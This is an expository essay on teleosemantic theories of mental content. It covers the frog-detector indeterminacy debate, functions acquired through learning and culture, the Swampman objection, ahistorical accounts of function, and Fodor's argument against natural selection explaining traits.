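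Goode and Griffiths took the argument further. If food had not helped frogs survive and reproduce, selection would not have favoured catching it, and frogs would have evolved to catch whatever did help. By the same reasoning, the state means *something that enhances fitness*. Artiga adds that the result would apply to every state that owes its content to selection. A frog's signal and a bee's dance would then both be about enhancing fitness, which is absurd. Selection always favours what enhances fitness, so this property will always be the most robust.

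### What went wrong, according to Goode and Griffiths

Goode and Griffiths blamed a misuse of Sober's test, which they thought works only for properties that compete to explain the same thing at the same level. Warmth and weight are competing explanations of why thick coats spread, so it makes sense to ask which mattered. Warmth and enhancing fitness don't compete, because the coat enhanced fitness by being warm.

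Similarly, suppose a toy uses a light sensor instead of holes and lets only red balls through. There is selection for redness, and also for colour rather than size. But if we have to choose between redness and colour, we get the silly result that there is selection for redness and none for colour, because a ball of another colour would not get through.

They concluded that several descriptions of the frog's state are correct, each suited to a different branch of biology, and called this "a genuine indeterminacy but a harmless one". A population geneticist might say that the frog detects things that enhance fitness, an ecologist that it detects flies, and a neuroanatomist that it detects moving black dots.

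Artiga objects that if content depends on an observer's explanatory purposes, a theory of this kind can't explain aboutness in physical terms, because purposes are themselves about things. Goode and Griffiths could reply that the state has all these contents at once, regardless of anyone's interests. But then, when a frog snaps at a pellet, its state is accurate if taken to represent a black dot and inaccurate if taken to represent a fly, and there is no answer to whether the frog has made a mistake.

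Artiga also rejects their diagnosis. Sober's test needs a case of each property occurring without the other. It fails for redness and colour because we can't even imagine a red ball that has no colour. But a coat could be warm without enhancing fitness, as in a desert, and it could enhance fitness without being warm. Similarly, there could be flies that aren't food, and food that isn't small or dark. Artiga concludes that these properties can be separated, and that Goode and Griffiths have misapplied Sober's distinction as well.

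This reply may be a little quick. Goode and Griffiths could say that being warm is a way of enhancing fitness *in the Arctic*. Similarly, having a certain shape is a way for a key to open a door only if the door has the right lock, yet it seems wrong to treat the key's shape and its ability to open the door as rival explanations. Such relations are common in science. If that is right, two properties need not be rival explanations even if we can imagine one without the other.

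### Artiga's objection to the argument itself

Artiga agrees with Goode and Griffiths that the target-of-selection argument fails, but for a different reason. When Sober asks whether a ball reached the bottom because of its size or its colour, he changes one property and keeps everything else the same, including the outcome he wants to explain. If the small balls were painted green, they would still end up at the bottom.

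We can't make such a change with the frog. Frogs with today's detector would have starved if flies had not been small, dark, moving things, because they would have missed the flies, and also if the small, dark, moving things had been pellets instead of flies. Either change removes the outcome, so both properties were causes by Sober's own standard. The argument reaches a different answer about red triangles only by changing the frog as well as the fly. That replaces the question of why frogs have the detector they have with the question of which other detector they might have had.

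This seems correct, and it explains why Sober's toy made the problem look easier than it is. The colour of the balls had no effect on where they went, but every property that might be the content of the frog's state made a difference to the frog. Being small, dark and moving set off the detector, and being nutritious kept the frog alive. Sober's distinction separates causes from free riders, so it can't decide between properties that are all causes.

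A defender might accept this and say that the counterfactuals are still a good guide to content, even if they aren't Sober's. Artiga doubts this. He supposes that flies nourish frogs because they contain certain proteins, which he calls proteins X. According to the target-of-selection argument, we should decide whether the frog's state means *fly* or *proteins X* by asking what would have happened if flies had lacked these proteins. Perhaps frogs would have evolved to hunt other animals that had them. But if those animals were too fast, too large or poisonous, it might have been easier for frogs to keep eating flies and adapt to whatever proteins the flies did contain.

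So what a frog now represents when it snaps at a fly would depend on how hard it would have been to catch some other animal, which its ancestors may never have met. Artiga finds this very implausible and thinks we should abandon the argument. He suggests, without working it out, that Fodor's own theory has the same fault, since Fodor's claim that specks cause the frog's state only because flies do is also a claim about which connection is more robust.

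The objection appeals to intuition, and defenders of teleosemantics often tell us to distrust our intuitions about content. They already ask us to believe that what a frog represents depends on what happened to its ancestors. But those events did happen, and a theory that derives functions from actual history has much less reason to make content depend on hunts that never took place.

### Shapiro and foraging theory

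In *Darwin and Disjunction*, Shapiro (1992) answers Fodor's claim that "piling on the teleology just doesn't help with the disjunction problem". Shapiro thinks Fodor assumes that the relation between a state and what it is about must be causal, and that anyone who assumes this is bound to run into the problem. He proposes looking instead at how biologists explain behaviour.

Fodor believed that any coextensive term could replace "flies" in the statement that selection favoured a state for representing things as flies. Shapiro's *Darwin and Disjunction* denies this on the ground that animals face problems, such as getting enough to eat, and that a state counts as a solution to a problem only under certain descriptions. He argues that foraging theory, the study of how animals search for and choose food, could not make any generalizations if solutions did not depend on description in this way.

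A standard model from that field illustrates such a generalization. Suppose a predator can catch large prey worth 60 units of energy, which take 10 seconds each to eat, or small prey worth 10 units, which take 5 seconds. If it finds large prey after every 10 seconds of searching, it can get 60 units every 20 seconds, or 3 units a second, by eating only large prey. Small prey yield only 2 units for each second spent eating them, so it should ignore them. If it finds large prey only after every 50 seconds of searching, eating only large prey yields 60 units a minute, or 1 unit a second, so it should eat small prey as well.

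The model is stated in terms of energy and time, so biologists can apply the same reasoning to a frog catching insects and a crab opening mussels. If we replaced energy with small, dark, moving things, the model would no longer apply to the crab. This is a good reason to describe what the frog gets as food, even if all the food in one pond is small, dark and moving.

Shapiro's proposal improves on choosing a description at will, because only some descriptions are used in general explanations. But *small, dark, moving thing* is also used in general explanations of how frogs' eyes and brains work. Fodor could also agree that ecologists need the word "food" to explain why snapping benefits the frog, and still deny that the frog's state represents anything as food. Similarly, we need to mention the money a thermostat saves to explain why its owner bought it, but the bending of its metal strip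 represents the temperature. Shapiro needs a further reason to think that the description that explains the benefit also gives the content.

### A trait with a whole chain of effects

Fodor's problem rests on the unrealistic assumption that dark specks and food always occur together in the frog's environment. In real ponds, some dark specks are inedible and some food is pale, so studying real ponds might avoid the problem. In 1995, Neander raised a second problem that doesn't depend on this assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her example, which involves a population of antelopes.

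Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. In Neander's example, some of the antelopes had haemoglobin with an altered shape, which spread because of what it did for them:

1. It increased the amount of oxygen they took up.
2. This allowed them to move to higher ground.
3. There they found richer pasture in summer.
4. The better food made them healthier, more resistant to disease, better at escaping predators and more attractive to mates.
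5. So they were more likely to survive and reproduce.

If the function of a trait is whatever helpful effects caused it to spread, the altered haemoglobin has the function of doing all five. Each effect contributed to the spread, rather than merely accompanying one that did. If the extra oxygen had not let the antelopes climb, or there had been no better grass at the top, the altered haemoglobin would not have spread in this way. The effects can also occur separately, since many animals take up more oxygen without going up a mountain.

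The frog's detector has a similar history. It responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them. This fed the frog and so helped it survive and reproduce. Suppose that only 70 in every 100 small, dark, moving things were edible, and that the frog never noticed a lot of the food around it. Many things would then be dark specks but not food, or food but not dark specks. But selection still favoured the detector because it responded to dark specks and because this fed the frog, so its history still includes both.

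In the haemoglobin case, Papineau's idea of a specific function picks out the first effect, taking up oxygen, because haemoglobin does this itself, while the later effects depend on lungs, legs and grass. If we apply the same rule to the frog's detector, we get *small, dark, moving thing*, but if we ask what the frog's tongue and stomach are for, we get *food*. Both are reasonable questions about parts of a single mechanism. Nicholas Agar proposed in 1993 that we combine the answers, so that the state means *small, dark, moving frog food*. This implies that the frog is wrong about the pellet.

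Agar's answer has the advantage of not arbitrarily excluding any property that mattered to selection. But it includes nutrition in the content, which is odd because the frog's eye can't detect nutrition. The content would also be false of a pale worm, even if the worm fed the frog perfectly well. Later theories select one part of the chain by giving special weight to the producer or the consumer. The encyclopedia describes these theories as well equipped to deal with both problems, but notes that philosophers dispute whether they succeed.

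### Accepting that the content is indeterminate

*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* cites attempts by thirteen philosophers or pairs of philosophers to solve the indeterminacy problem, and still treats it as unsolved. The problem may have no solution. The frog's state may have content, and be true when there is a healthy fly and false when there is only a hand, without any fact about whether it means *fly*, *food* or *small, dark, moving thing*.

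In 1995 Daniel Dennett accepted this kind of indeterminacy and saw nothing wrong with it. He was influenced by Quine, who had argued that rival translations of a language can fit all the evidence, with no further fact to make one of them correct. On Dennett's view, if two descriptions of a frog work equally well, there may be nothing left to discover about which is true.

Papineau reached a similar conclusion in 1998, but only for creatures that have no beliefs and desires. His theory suggests why beliefs and desires make a difference. If Joan is hungry and bites into a wax apple, acting on her belief that it was an apple didn't satisfy her desire, so we have a reason to call the belief false. A frog that swallows a pellet hasn't got what it needed, but if it has no separate desire for food, we can't ask whether the pellet satisfied that desire.

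This distinction is sensible, but Papineau's theory derives the contents of beliefs from those of desires, so a creature with desires has determinate beliefs only if its desires are determinate. Desires are products of selection too. Joan's hunger presumably evolved because it led her ancestors to eat things that looked and tasted like food, and also because those things nourished them. If it is a desire for things that taste right, a wax apple with the right flavour would satisfy it. So the question we asked about the frog's detector also applies to her hunger.

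Artiga, following Price, argues against accepting indeterminacy even in frogs, because if we allow it there, it will be very hard to keep it out of more complicated animals, whose states do seem to have specific contents. A theory that couldn't distinguish a person's belief that Dolly the sheep has a heart from the belief that she has kidneys would be wrong about our own minds, which are the ones we know best.

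In 2021 Bergman defended what he calls indeterminacy realism, the view that some representations have indeterminate contents. He compares this to the vagueness of a word like "bald", which applies to some men and clearly doesn't apply to others, while for those in between there may be no answer. Nobody thinks this makes the word meaningless. Similarly, the frog's state could clearly represent the fly and clearly not represent the hand, with the pellet in between. Bergman adds that this would explain why philosophers have disagreed about the frog for so long.

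The comparison with vagueness makes indeterminacy look much less alarming, but it isn't perfect. People who draw the line for "bald" in different places still agree that baldness depends on hair. *Food* and *small, dark, moving thing* are different sorts of property, and no series of small steps leads from one to the other.

Bergman also argues that indeterminacy in frogs need not spread to human beliefs and desires. One reason to think so is that people, unlike a frog with one signal and one response, can combine their concepts. Joan can wonder whether an animal could have a heart and no kidneys, or decide that what looks like an apple is only wax. But on a teleosemantic theory, a concept's contribution to such thoughts must itself come from a selected function. Joan's ancestors never met an animal with a heart and no kidneys, so the theory still has to explain how selection or learning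 gave her two concepts with different contents.

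## Which histories give functions, and beings that have none, from 1987

If functions came only from the evolution of species, teleosemantics might explain how we think about food and predators, but not much else. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* (2019), call this the problem of novel contents. For example, Joan stops her car because she believes the traffic light is red. None of her ancestors gained anything by noticing traffic lights, so evolution can't have given her a mechanism with the specific function of registering them. John's wish to bury his phone is no easier to explain.

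Most defenders of teleosemantics reply that evolution is only one kind of selection. In the wider sense they need, selection starts with things that vary, and some of these last or multiply at the expense of others because of what they do. Several processes seem to fit:

| Process | What varies | What remains | Why it remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Inherited traits | Traits that spread through the population | They helped ancestors survive and reproduce |
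| Learning by reward | An animal's responses | Responses that the animal repeats | They led to rewards |
| Cultural copying | Practices, tools and words | The ones that people go on copying | Their effects led people to copy them |
| Neural selection | Connections between nerve cells | Connections that outlast their rivals | They produced a useful effect |

Nicholas Shea later made a longer list, and it is disputed whether gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, belongs on it.

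### Learning by reward

Dretske and Papineau had already accepted that learning by reward can create functions. If John got chocolate as a boy by putting coins into a machine, his urge to put coins in may have the function of getting chocolate, even though none of his ancestors saw such a machine.

In work from 2011 and 2019, Justin Garson applied the idea to connections in the brain. Garson and Papineau describe a rat in a new environment where red things are edible and blue things are not. Red things activate one neuron and blue things activate another, and both neurons connect to a third that makes the rat feed. The rat tries a red thing and gets food, then tries a blue thing and gets nothing. As a result, the first connection survives and the second disappears. The first connection now has the function of making the rat feed, because that effect explains why it outlasted the second.

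A follower of Millikan derives a content from this function by asking what feeding needed to succeed. It needed something edible, so the connection's activity means *something edible*. Neander's later theory gives more weight to what the producer responds to, so on that theory the activity means *something red*. Learning can therefore give the rat a new representation, but it doesn't settle the dispute about the frog.

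Some evidence suggests that brains work like this. An unexpected reward makes cells in the midbrain release dopamine, and Garson and Papineau find it plausible that the dopamine strengthens only the connections that took part in the rewarded behaviour. They admit that neuroscientists understand this strengthening less well than the release. Real learning involves large groups of connections, but the same reasoning would apply if one whole group outlasted another.

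### Retention without copying

Millikan's definition of a direct proper function requires copies of earlier items, but connections between neurons don't have offspring. In 2008 Justine Kingsbury objected that anyone who describes learning as selection has to say what reproduces. If someone considers two hypotheses and rejects one, the other remains but isn't copied, which she called sorting rather than selection.

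Garson and Papineau agree that successful neural connections aren't copied. A successful connection may help a neuron to grow more connections, but the new ones aren't copies of it. Similarly, a woman's first child may bring her so much joy that she has a second, but the second child isn't a copy of the first. They conclude that functions don't require copying. They define a trait's function as the effect that contributed in the past to its differential reproduction *or* its differential persistence, which means lasting better than other members of its population.

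This seems to let in too much. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but hardness isn't their function. Garson and Papineau give two reasons for excluding rocks. First, members of a genuine population affect one another's prospects. One neural connection's survival makes another's less likely, but according to them one rock's erosion doesn't affect the next. Second, selection among neurons can be cumulative. In zebrafish, a nerve fibre from the eye that wins a place in the brain can grow new branches and compete for more places, while rocks that survive don't go on to develop anything.

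Neither reason is quite enough. Stones on a beach grind against each other, so a hard stone may well shorten the lives of its softer neighbours. Garson and Papineau are also reluctant to insist on cumulative selection, because of the peppered moths of Manchester. Dark moths rose from a small fraction of the population in the 1840s to more than 90% by the 1890s, largely because of industrial pollution. Many people would say that the dark wings have the function of camouflage, even though they may have spread in a single step. It might be better to require competition for something limited, such as a target neuron for connections or a place in the next generation for moths. Stones don't compete for anything.

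### Culture and the recent past

As early as 1984, Millikan's theory allowed cultural copying to give things functions. Suppose the families in a valley prepare a poisonous root in different ways, and only soaking it overnight removes the poison. The families that soak it stay healthy, and others copy whatever healthy families do. Eventually everyone soaks the root, and the practice has the function of removing poison, even if the villagers think they are pleasing a river spirit. That belief helps the theory, because if they had copied the practice knowing what it was for, its function might have come from their thoughts, which a theory of content can't take for granted.

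Griffiths in 1993 and Godfrey-Smith in 1994 proposed that only recent selection determines functions. This would explain why penguins' flippers aren't for flying, even though their ancestors flew with the forelimbs that became flippers. Selection can continue after every penguin has flippers, because it removes harmful mutations. A penguin that hatches with flippers that can't propel it will probably leave no chicks. These occasional defects provide the variation for selection, and good flippers persist because penguins swim with them.

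On this version, if no such mutations appeared for a long time, there would be no selection, and flippers would seem to lose their function while penguins still swam with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schwartz proposed in 1999 that a trait keeps its function during such a gap if it is still useful. That is sensible, but it makes functions depend partly on present usefulness, which the historical account was meant to avoid. Counting only recent history also allows contents to change. If a population of frogs had eaten only beetles for long enough, flies would no longer help to determine what the frogs' signal meant.

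### Things that are new

Some new items, such as a bee's new dance, were not themselves selected and have only a derived function. If a chameleon sits on a shade of yellow that no chameleon has ever met, its colour has the derived function of hiding it against that yellow. Selection acted on variants of the colour-changing mechanism rather than on this colour, and the mechanism persisted because matching the background hid chameleons.

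Garson and Papineau explain classical conditioning in the same way. If a dog often hears a bell before it gets food, the neurons for the bell and the food fire together and become connected, whatever effect this has on the dog. The connection is not selected over others, but selection gave the dog a mechanism for recording regularities in its surroundings. The connection therefore represents that food follows the bell.

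The mechanism of reward learning also evolved, so one could say its products have derived functions, without appealing to neural selection. Garson and Papineau concede that the two approaches nearly always agree, but they think the two disagree about addiction. Nicotine and cocaine trigger dopamine release without any biological benefit, and the dopamine strengthens the connections that led the person to take the drug. They find it natural to say that the behaviour now has the function of getting the drug. That can't be a derived function, because the mechanism evolved to reinforce beneficial behaviour. The example is suggestive, but someone who regards addiction as a malfunction of reward learning could reply that drug-seeking has a cause but no function.

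Rats and dogs are still a long way from Joan's concept of a traffic light. Millikan has made the most detailed proposals about how we acquire such concepts. In 2000 she argued that some of our learning mechanisms evolved to recognise things of a general sort, such as faces, and that each acquires a narrower purpose when, for example, we meet a particular person. In 2017 she added a process for new kinds of things. Suppose a man's mechanism for recognising a certain stuff responds to both candyfloss and fibreglass insulation. He eats some candyfloss and concludes that the stuff is sweet, then tries some fibreglass and concludes that it isn't. To escape the contradiction, he discards the mechanism or splits it in two. Ways of recognising things vary, and the ones that last are those that don't lead to contradictions.

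This test is a promising way to explain how people stop confusing two things, but it doesn't explain everything about a concept. The man must be able to think that something is sweet, and that it isn't, before he can contradict himself. The test also can't explain how Joan distinguishes cordates from renates, since no animal she met would lead her into a contradiction if she used a single concept for both.

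Garson and Papineau describe their extension to concepts as only a sketch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls sophisticated concepts the most serious objection to teleological theories. Quarks are everywhere, so nobody could have gained an advantage over others by detecting when one was present, and future events and things that don't exist can't have rewarded anyone. The encyclopedia adds that no naturalistic theory yet makes clear how we think about democracy, or even carburettors. Selection during an animal's life explains well how a rat represents a new food, but it does not yet explain most of what Joan thinks.

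### Swampman

All these accounts of content require a history. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson, in *Knowing One's Own Mind*, imagined a creature without one. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson's body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. This Swampman appears to greet Davidson's friends and seems to write articles on philosophy, and no one can tell the difference. But Davidson held that Swampman doesn't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and doesn't mean anything by the sounds he makes.

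Davidson thought that Swampman couldn't mean *house* by "house" because he hadn't learned the word in the right circumstances. In a note, Davidson added that Swampman could come to think, and only needed time to acquire a causal history. Neither point involved selection, but Millikan, who had described a similar double in 1984, held that it had no thoughts because it had the wrong evolutionary history.

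Teleosemantics seems to imply that Swampman's heart isn't for pumping and that none of his brain states is true or false. How long he lacks functions depends on the version of the theory. If learned states get their functions from an evolved learning mechanism, he can't acquire functions by learning, because his mechanism didn't evolve and has no function to pass on. On Garson's account, he could apparently acquire them as soon as a reward preserved one connection in his brain at the expense of another. Even on this account, he would have no thoughts before then, whereas most people would say that he has thoughts from the beginning.

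### The reply that the intuition is mistaken

Neander thought we could explain this intuition away. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye comes from a process of design, counting natural selection as one. We get used to inferring functions from intricate structure, and we wrongly do the same in an imaginary case where the structure is an accident. She and Millikan compared beliefs with water. In 1700 it was natural to think there could be water that wasn't H2O, but if water is H2O, this was never possible. Similarly, a Swampman with beliefs may be easy to imagine but impossible.

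Millikan supports this in *On Swampkinds* (1996) by asking what makes human beings a subject for science. She says we can learn about frogs by dissecting one because frogs come from other frogs and have faced similar selection. No such history connects people in general with Swampman. We can infer that he salivates, because people salivate, so Davidson does, and so does his replica. Millikan accepts this inference but says it depends on logic, not on any causal connection that a science of human beings could study. Swampman also isn't tall or short, since there is no group to compare him with, and his brain is no more for thinking than for making soup.

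If this argument rested mainly on membership of our species, it would also wrongly imply that intelligent aliens don't think. Her further claim that nothing counts as thinking unless it has a purpose is more relevant, because aliens could have brains that evolved for thinking. But someone who believes that Swampman thinks will reject that claim.

Millikan's other argument is harder to answer. Suppose the lightning produces a replica of Joan, and someone says that the replica's states are about whatever tends to cause them. Millikan asks under what conditions. If only actual encounters count, the replica might use her cat-state once in her life, on meeting a fox. If every possible situation counts, we have to include places full of mechanical rabbits and worlds where all the apples are orange and oblong. "Normal conditions" would fall between these, but Joan's ancestry and upbringing help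 determine what is normal for her, and the replica has neither. This shows how difficult it would be to say what the replica is thinking about, though it doesn't quite show that she isn't thinking.

Consciousness is a further difficulty. Many philosophers believe that whether someone is conscious depends only on their body's physical state at that moment. If so, when Joan's replica faces a red light, it presumably seems to her that something is red, which looks like an intentional state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. Dretske denied that consciousness depends only on what is inside the body, while Neander and Papineau held that a being could be conscious without having genuine intentional states.

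A student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, convinced Papineau that this wasn't enough by asking whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople for meat. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman* (2001), Papineau recounts that he first answered that they might be conscious. But most people who eat beef think cows are conscious. They regard killing a person as worse because people make plans and form relationships, which takes more than consciousness. If Swamppeople had no representations, they couldn't make plans, so it would apparently be no worse to eat them than to eat cows.

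David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson had a similar objection. In a simplified version of their case, a surgeon plans to replace a damaged part of a patient's brain with a silicon implant. Overnight a perfect replica forms by chance in the laboratory, and the surgeon implants it by mistake. The patient can form all her usual beliefs again. It would be absurd for her to complain that her implant had no history of selection.

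### The reply that the intuition is irrelevant

Papineau had previously argued that a good theory could override our intuitions about Swampman. In 2001 he argued instead that the intuitions may be true but don't matter. On his view, teleosemantics is the claim that the states that play the role of beliefs and desires in the actual world are states with selected functions. In an imaginary world, other states might play that role, and we would care about people there just as much.

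Papineau compares the Swampman case with that of a thirsty traveller in an alien desert who finds a clear, drinkable liquid that isn't H2O. She would be glad to drink it, but that is no objection to the claim that water on earth is H2O. Whether we should call Swampman's states "beliefs" depends on how we use the word when talking about imaginary cases, and Papineau doesn't think his theory has to settle that.

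He accepts that actual cases would be different, and that his theory would be false if there were plenty of real Swamppeople. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that one can make the Swampman objection without a fictitious creature, and Porter (2020) also appeals to actual cases. Sebastián (2017) argues that it is enough if, for all we know, such cases might exist.

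Ordinary mutations are a mild case of this kind. The first frog with a slightly better detector had no history of selection for the improvement, even if it caught more flies. Papineau allows that a theory can set aside a few exceptions for simplicity, as chemists might with rare molecules of heavy water. But every improvement that selection spread must have begun this way, so these exceptions are not rare.

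Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson argued in 2002 that Papineau's selection-based theory of content collapses into a form of functionalism, the view that a belief is whatever state does a certain job. Schulte (2020) argues that the mere possibility of a Swampman with thoughts conflicts with the aim of reducing content to selection. If Swampman could think about cats without any selection, then thinking about cats can't consist in having been selected.

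To explain why history would still be worth knowing, Papineau gives the example of a bicycle that someone now uses as a spinning wheel. If we know it began as a bicycle, we can understand why it spins cotton so awkwardly. That is a good reason for psychologists to study selection, but the original hope was that selection would explain what makes Joan's belief a belief about a cat.

### Functions without history

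Some philosophers keep the idea that content depends on functions but explain functions without appealing to past selection. Bence Nanay argues that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping because pumping would contribute to the organism's fitness. He applies this to the representations that guide action most directly. To pick up a cup, you have to represent its position, size and weight. A state represents these if carrying information about them would contribute to your fitness. Joan's replica could therefore represent a cup as soon as she reached for one.

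Timothy Schroeder bases functions on regulation. A part has the function of doing whatever some system regulates it towards doing, in the way the body regulates its own temperature. A state in a toad represents prey if a system in the toad corrects the state whenever it doesn't match the presence of prey. A replica of the toad would have the same system and so the same contents.

Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, points out that both theories depend on what certain parts of the brain are disposed to do. Schroeder's theory requires a system that would correct the state if it failed to match the world, and Nanay's requires one that would use the state's information to increase the organism's fitness. Whether a system would do either depends on the rest of the body and the environment, so we have to specify which body and environment we mean.

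Suppose first that we mean the actual ones. If Joan is wearing a blindfold, her visual system can't correct its states, and on Schroeder's theory they lose their content. But people can have visual hallucinations in complete darkness. Nanay's theory has trouble with animals that can no longer do anything to improve their fitness, because they are seriously injured or because keepers protect them and control their breeding. Their states would lose their content too. Nanay distinguishes actions from mere movements by the representations that cause them, so these animals would no longer perform any actions, though they obviously do.

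The natural way to avoid this is to say that a blindfold only masks what the visual system can do. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because it would dissolve under standard conditions, which don't include cling film. For a visual system, standard conditions would presumably include light, working eyes and the right connections between the eyes and the brain. Hundertmark asks what makes these conditions standard, and thinks the most plausible answer is that everything works as designed in them. In an organism, design is a matter of past selection. If that is right, the theory depends on history after all, and Swampman is a problem for it again.

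The second half of this dilemma is a challenge rather than a proof, and Hundertmark qualifies it with "plausibly". An animal can survive in many conditions that deceive its senses, so defining standard conditions as those that keep the organism alive, without mentioning the past, wouldn't pick out the right ones. The problem of Millikan's mechanical rabbits would then return.

Hundertmark thinks the best solution is to assign functions to types of traits, as Gualtiero Piccinini does. On Piccinini's account, the function of a trait is its regular contribution to an organism's biological goals, such as surviving, developing, reproducing and helping its relatives. Joan's visual system keeps its function while she is blindfolded because systems of that type regularly help those who have them.

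We then need to know whether the visual system of Joan's replica belongs to the same type. If types depend on descent, it doesn't, and history matters again. If types depend on structure, it does belong, but a badly deformed eye might then not count as an eye, which is Millikan's problem about the diseased heart. Nanay based functions on individual traits because he doubted that anyone could sort traits into types without circularity. Hundertmark notes that Nanay's doubts apply here.

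### Copies made on purpose

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy specifies that no machine copied Swampman from Davidson, which is important because a historical theory may give functions to a deliberate copy. Suppose a machine scans Joan and builds an exact duplicate. The duplicate's heart is a copy of Joan's, so on Millikan's definition it seems to be for pumping. The machine would copy a tumour just as faithfully, but ordinary inheritance also passes on harmful mutations. If copying gives the heart its function, the duplicate could also have Joan's belief about the cat as soon as the machine had finished.

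The result is less obvious on Garson's account, because the duplicate's connections never outlasted any rivals in the duplicate's own brain. But they are copies of connections that outlasted rivals in Joan's brain, and since Garson's definition allows reproduction as well as persistence, he could probably say that they inherited their functions. Papineau considers a reply on which an ordinary implant would have "a selectional history of a sort" through the beliefs and desires of the technician who made it. On this reply, the duplicate would have one too. Papineau's 2001 view leaves open whether the accidental replica has beliefs.

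Nanay holds that two physically identical beings in the same situation have the same functions, so it doesn't matter whether a machine or lightning made the copy. Piccinini can agree if structure alone determines an organ's type.

On Millikan's view, by contrast, Joan's duplicate can have beliefs while her physically identical swamp replica has none. Examining their brains could not show which was which. Some critics object that this makes content unknowable when we don't know the relevant history. Millikan could reply that a banknote and a perfect forgery are also physically alike, and that we have to find out who printed them to tell them apart.

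## Fodor's argument that only a mind or a law can select for a trait, 2007 to 2013

Accounts that derive a trait's function from its history of selection assume that there are facts about which traits selection favoured and which only accompanied them. In 1990 Fodor argued that such facts are too coarse to determine what a frog's state is about. By 2007 he had come to doubt that there are such facts. If he was right, hearts were never selected for pumping blood rather than for thumping, so they have no selected function, and teleosemantics has no selected functions with which to explain content.

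In *Against Darwinism* (2008), Fodor explains that he had meant to criticise evolutionary psychology, which tries to explain features of the mind as adaptations. While writing, he decided that the fault lay in the idea of an adaptation. He thought the evidence for evolution was overwhelming, and he accepted that people and chimpanzees have a fairly recent common ancestor. He doubted only that natural selection explains why creatures have the traits they have.

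### The argument

Let T and T* be coextensive traits, such as a heart's pumping and its thumping. Fodor's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain by natural selection why creatures have T, we have to say that there was selection for T.
2. "Selection for" creates an intensional context, so there can be selection for T and not for T*, even though every creature with one trait has the other.
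3. Whether there was selection for T and not for T* depends on counterfactuals about which trait would have spread if the two had come apart.
4. Only two things could make these counterfactuals true: the intentions of whoever does the selecting, or laws about which traits win.
5. Natural selection has no intentions.
6. There are no laws about which traits win, because a trait's effect on fitness depends too much on its context.
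7. So natural selection can't explain why creatures have the traits they have.

The second step is common ground, since Sober had drawn the distinction between selection of and selection for in much the same way. For the third, Fodor returns to the frog. Saying there was selection for snapping at flies means that snapping would not have spread in a world much like ours where most small dark things were pellets. Fodor admits he can't prove the fourth step but is willing to bet "moderate sums" on it.

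Fodor's example of a mind selecting for a trait is Granny, who breeds zinnias to sell on market day. She breeds from the plants that fetch the best prices, and these happen to have the most elaborate roots. She is selecting for market value and not for roots, which she may know nothing about. Because she intends to breed for market value, she would breed from the plants with short roots if those sold best.

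Fodor says Granny needn't be clever, or even conscious, to select for a trait. A robot could do it, provided it selected with an end in view. If Mother Nature had ends in view, they would settle what she selects for in the same way, but she doesn't exist, and "Nothing cramps one's causal powers like not existing." Fodor accuses popular writers on evolution of relying on her anyway when they write about what genes want. The biologist Richard Lewontin sympathized with this complaint. In the New York Review of Books, he traced much of the confusion to Darwin's phrase "natural selection", which Darwin took from the work of plant and animal breeders.

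The second option is a law that creatures with T do better than creatures with T*. Such a law would hold in imaginary cases as well as actual ones, and it wouldn't require anyone to intend anything. But Fodor thinks there are no such laws. Being green helps a creature on a green background but harms it on a brown one. Even on a green background, camouflage may hide the creature from its mates. A trait's effect also depends on the creature's other traits, because the creature lives or dies as a whole.

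Fodor does not object to laws that hold only if nothing interferes, which most sciences outside physics have. In those cases, interference hides an underlying tendency. The world contains plenty of large animals and plenty of small ones, and he denies that either kind has an underlying tendency to do better than the other. Making the laws probabilistic would not help. If a trait T probably raises fitness, and T* is coextensive with T, then T* is just as likely to be present when fitness is high.

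Fodor concludes that explanations by natural selection are historical narratives. Napoleon lost at Waterloo because mud stopped his cavalry, but there is no law about mud and battles. We can explain how each rich person got rich, though there is no general theory of getting rich. Such stories can be true, but on Fodor's view they don't show what would have happened otherwise, so they can't restore the notion of selection for a trait. For example, small mammals outlasted the dinosaurs, and we can tell one story in which their size mattered and another in which their tolerance of a changing climate did.

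### The charge of circularity

*Against Darwinism* also makes a separate objection, that selection theories of content are circular. Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths had described the view that a thought is about predators because mechanisms selected for detecting predators produced it. Fodor replies that "selected for" is itself one of the notions the theory is supposed to explain, and that he doesn't suppose "intentionality can explain itself".

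The inference from intensional to intentional is too quick, because an explanation can distinguish cordates from renates without involving a mind. "Selected for" would bring a mind into the theory only if a selector's intentions were needed to make it true, which the fourth and sixth steps are meant to establish. The charge of circularity therefore depends on those steps, and it fails if anything other than intentions can separate T from T*.

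Fodor puts a second, better version of the argument in a note. We can describe a peacock's tail before we know what it was selected for. But if the content of a state *consists in* what the state was selected for, we can't then discover that the state was selected for having that content. I think defenders of teleosemantics should accept this. They can say that the frog's detector spread because it made the tongue shoot out when there were flies about, which doesn't mention content, and then derive the content from that. But they can't then give the detector's content as a further explanation of why it spread.

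### What the book of 2010 added

Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini extended the case in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). About half of the book describes biological findings that, they argue, make natural selection less important than most biologists believe. Many of these findings concern causes inside the organism, such as the way its development limits the variations that can occur.

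Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini compare Darwin with the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whom Fodor had long opposed. In *It Got Eaten*, Godfrey-Smith describes Skinner's theory as saying that animals produce new behaviour spontaneously, and that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely in similar circumstances. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini think both men tried to explain an organism's features by its surroundings and neglected what was going on inside it.

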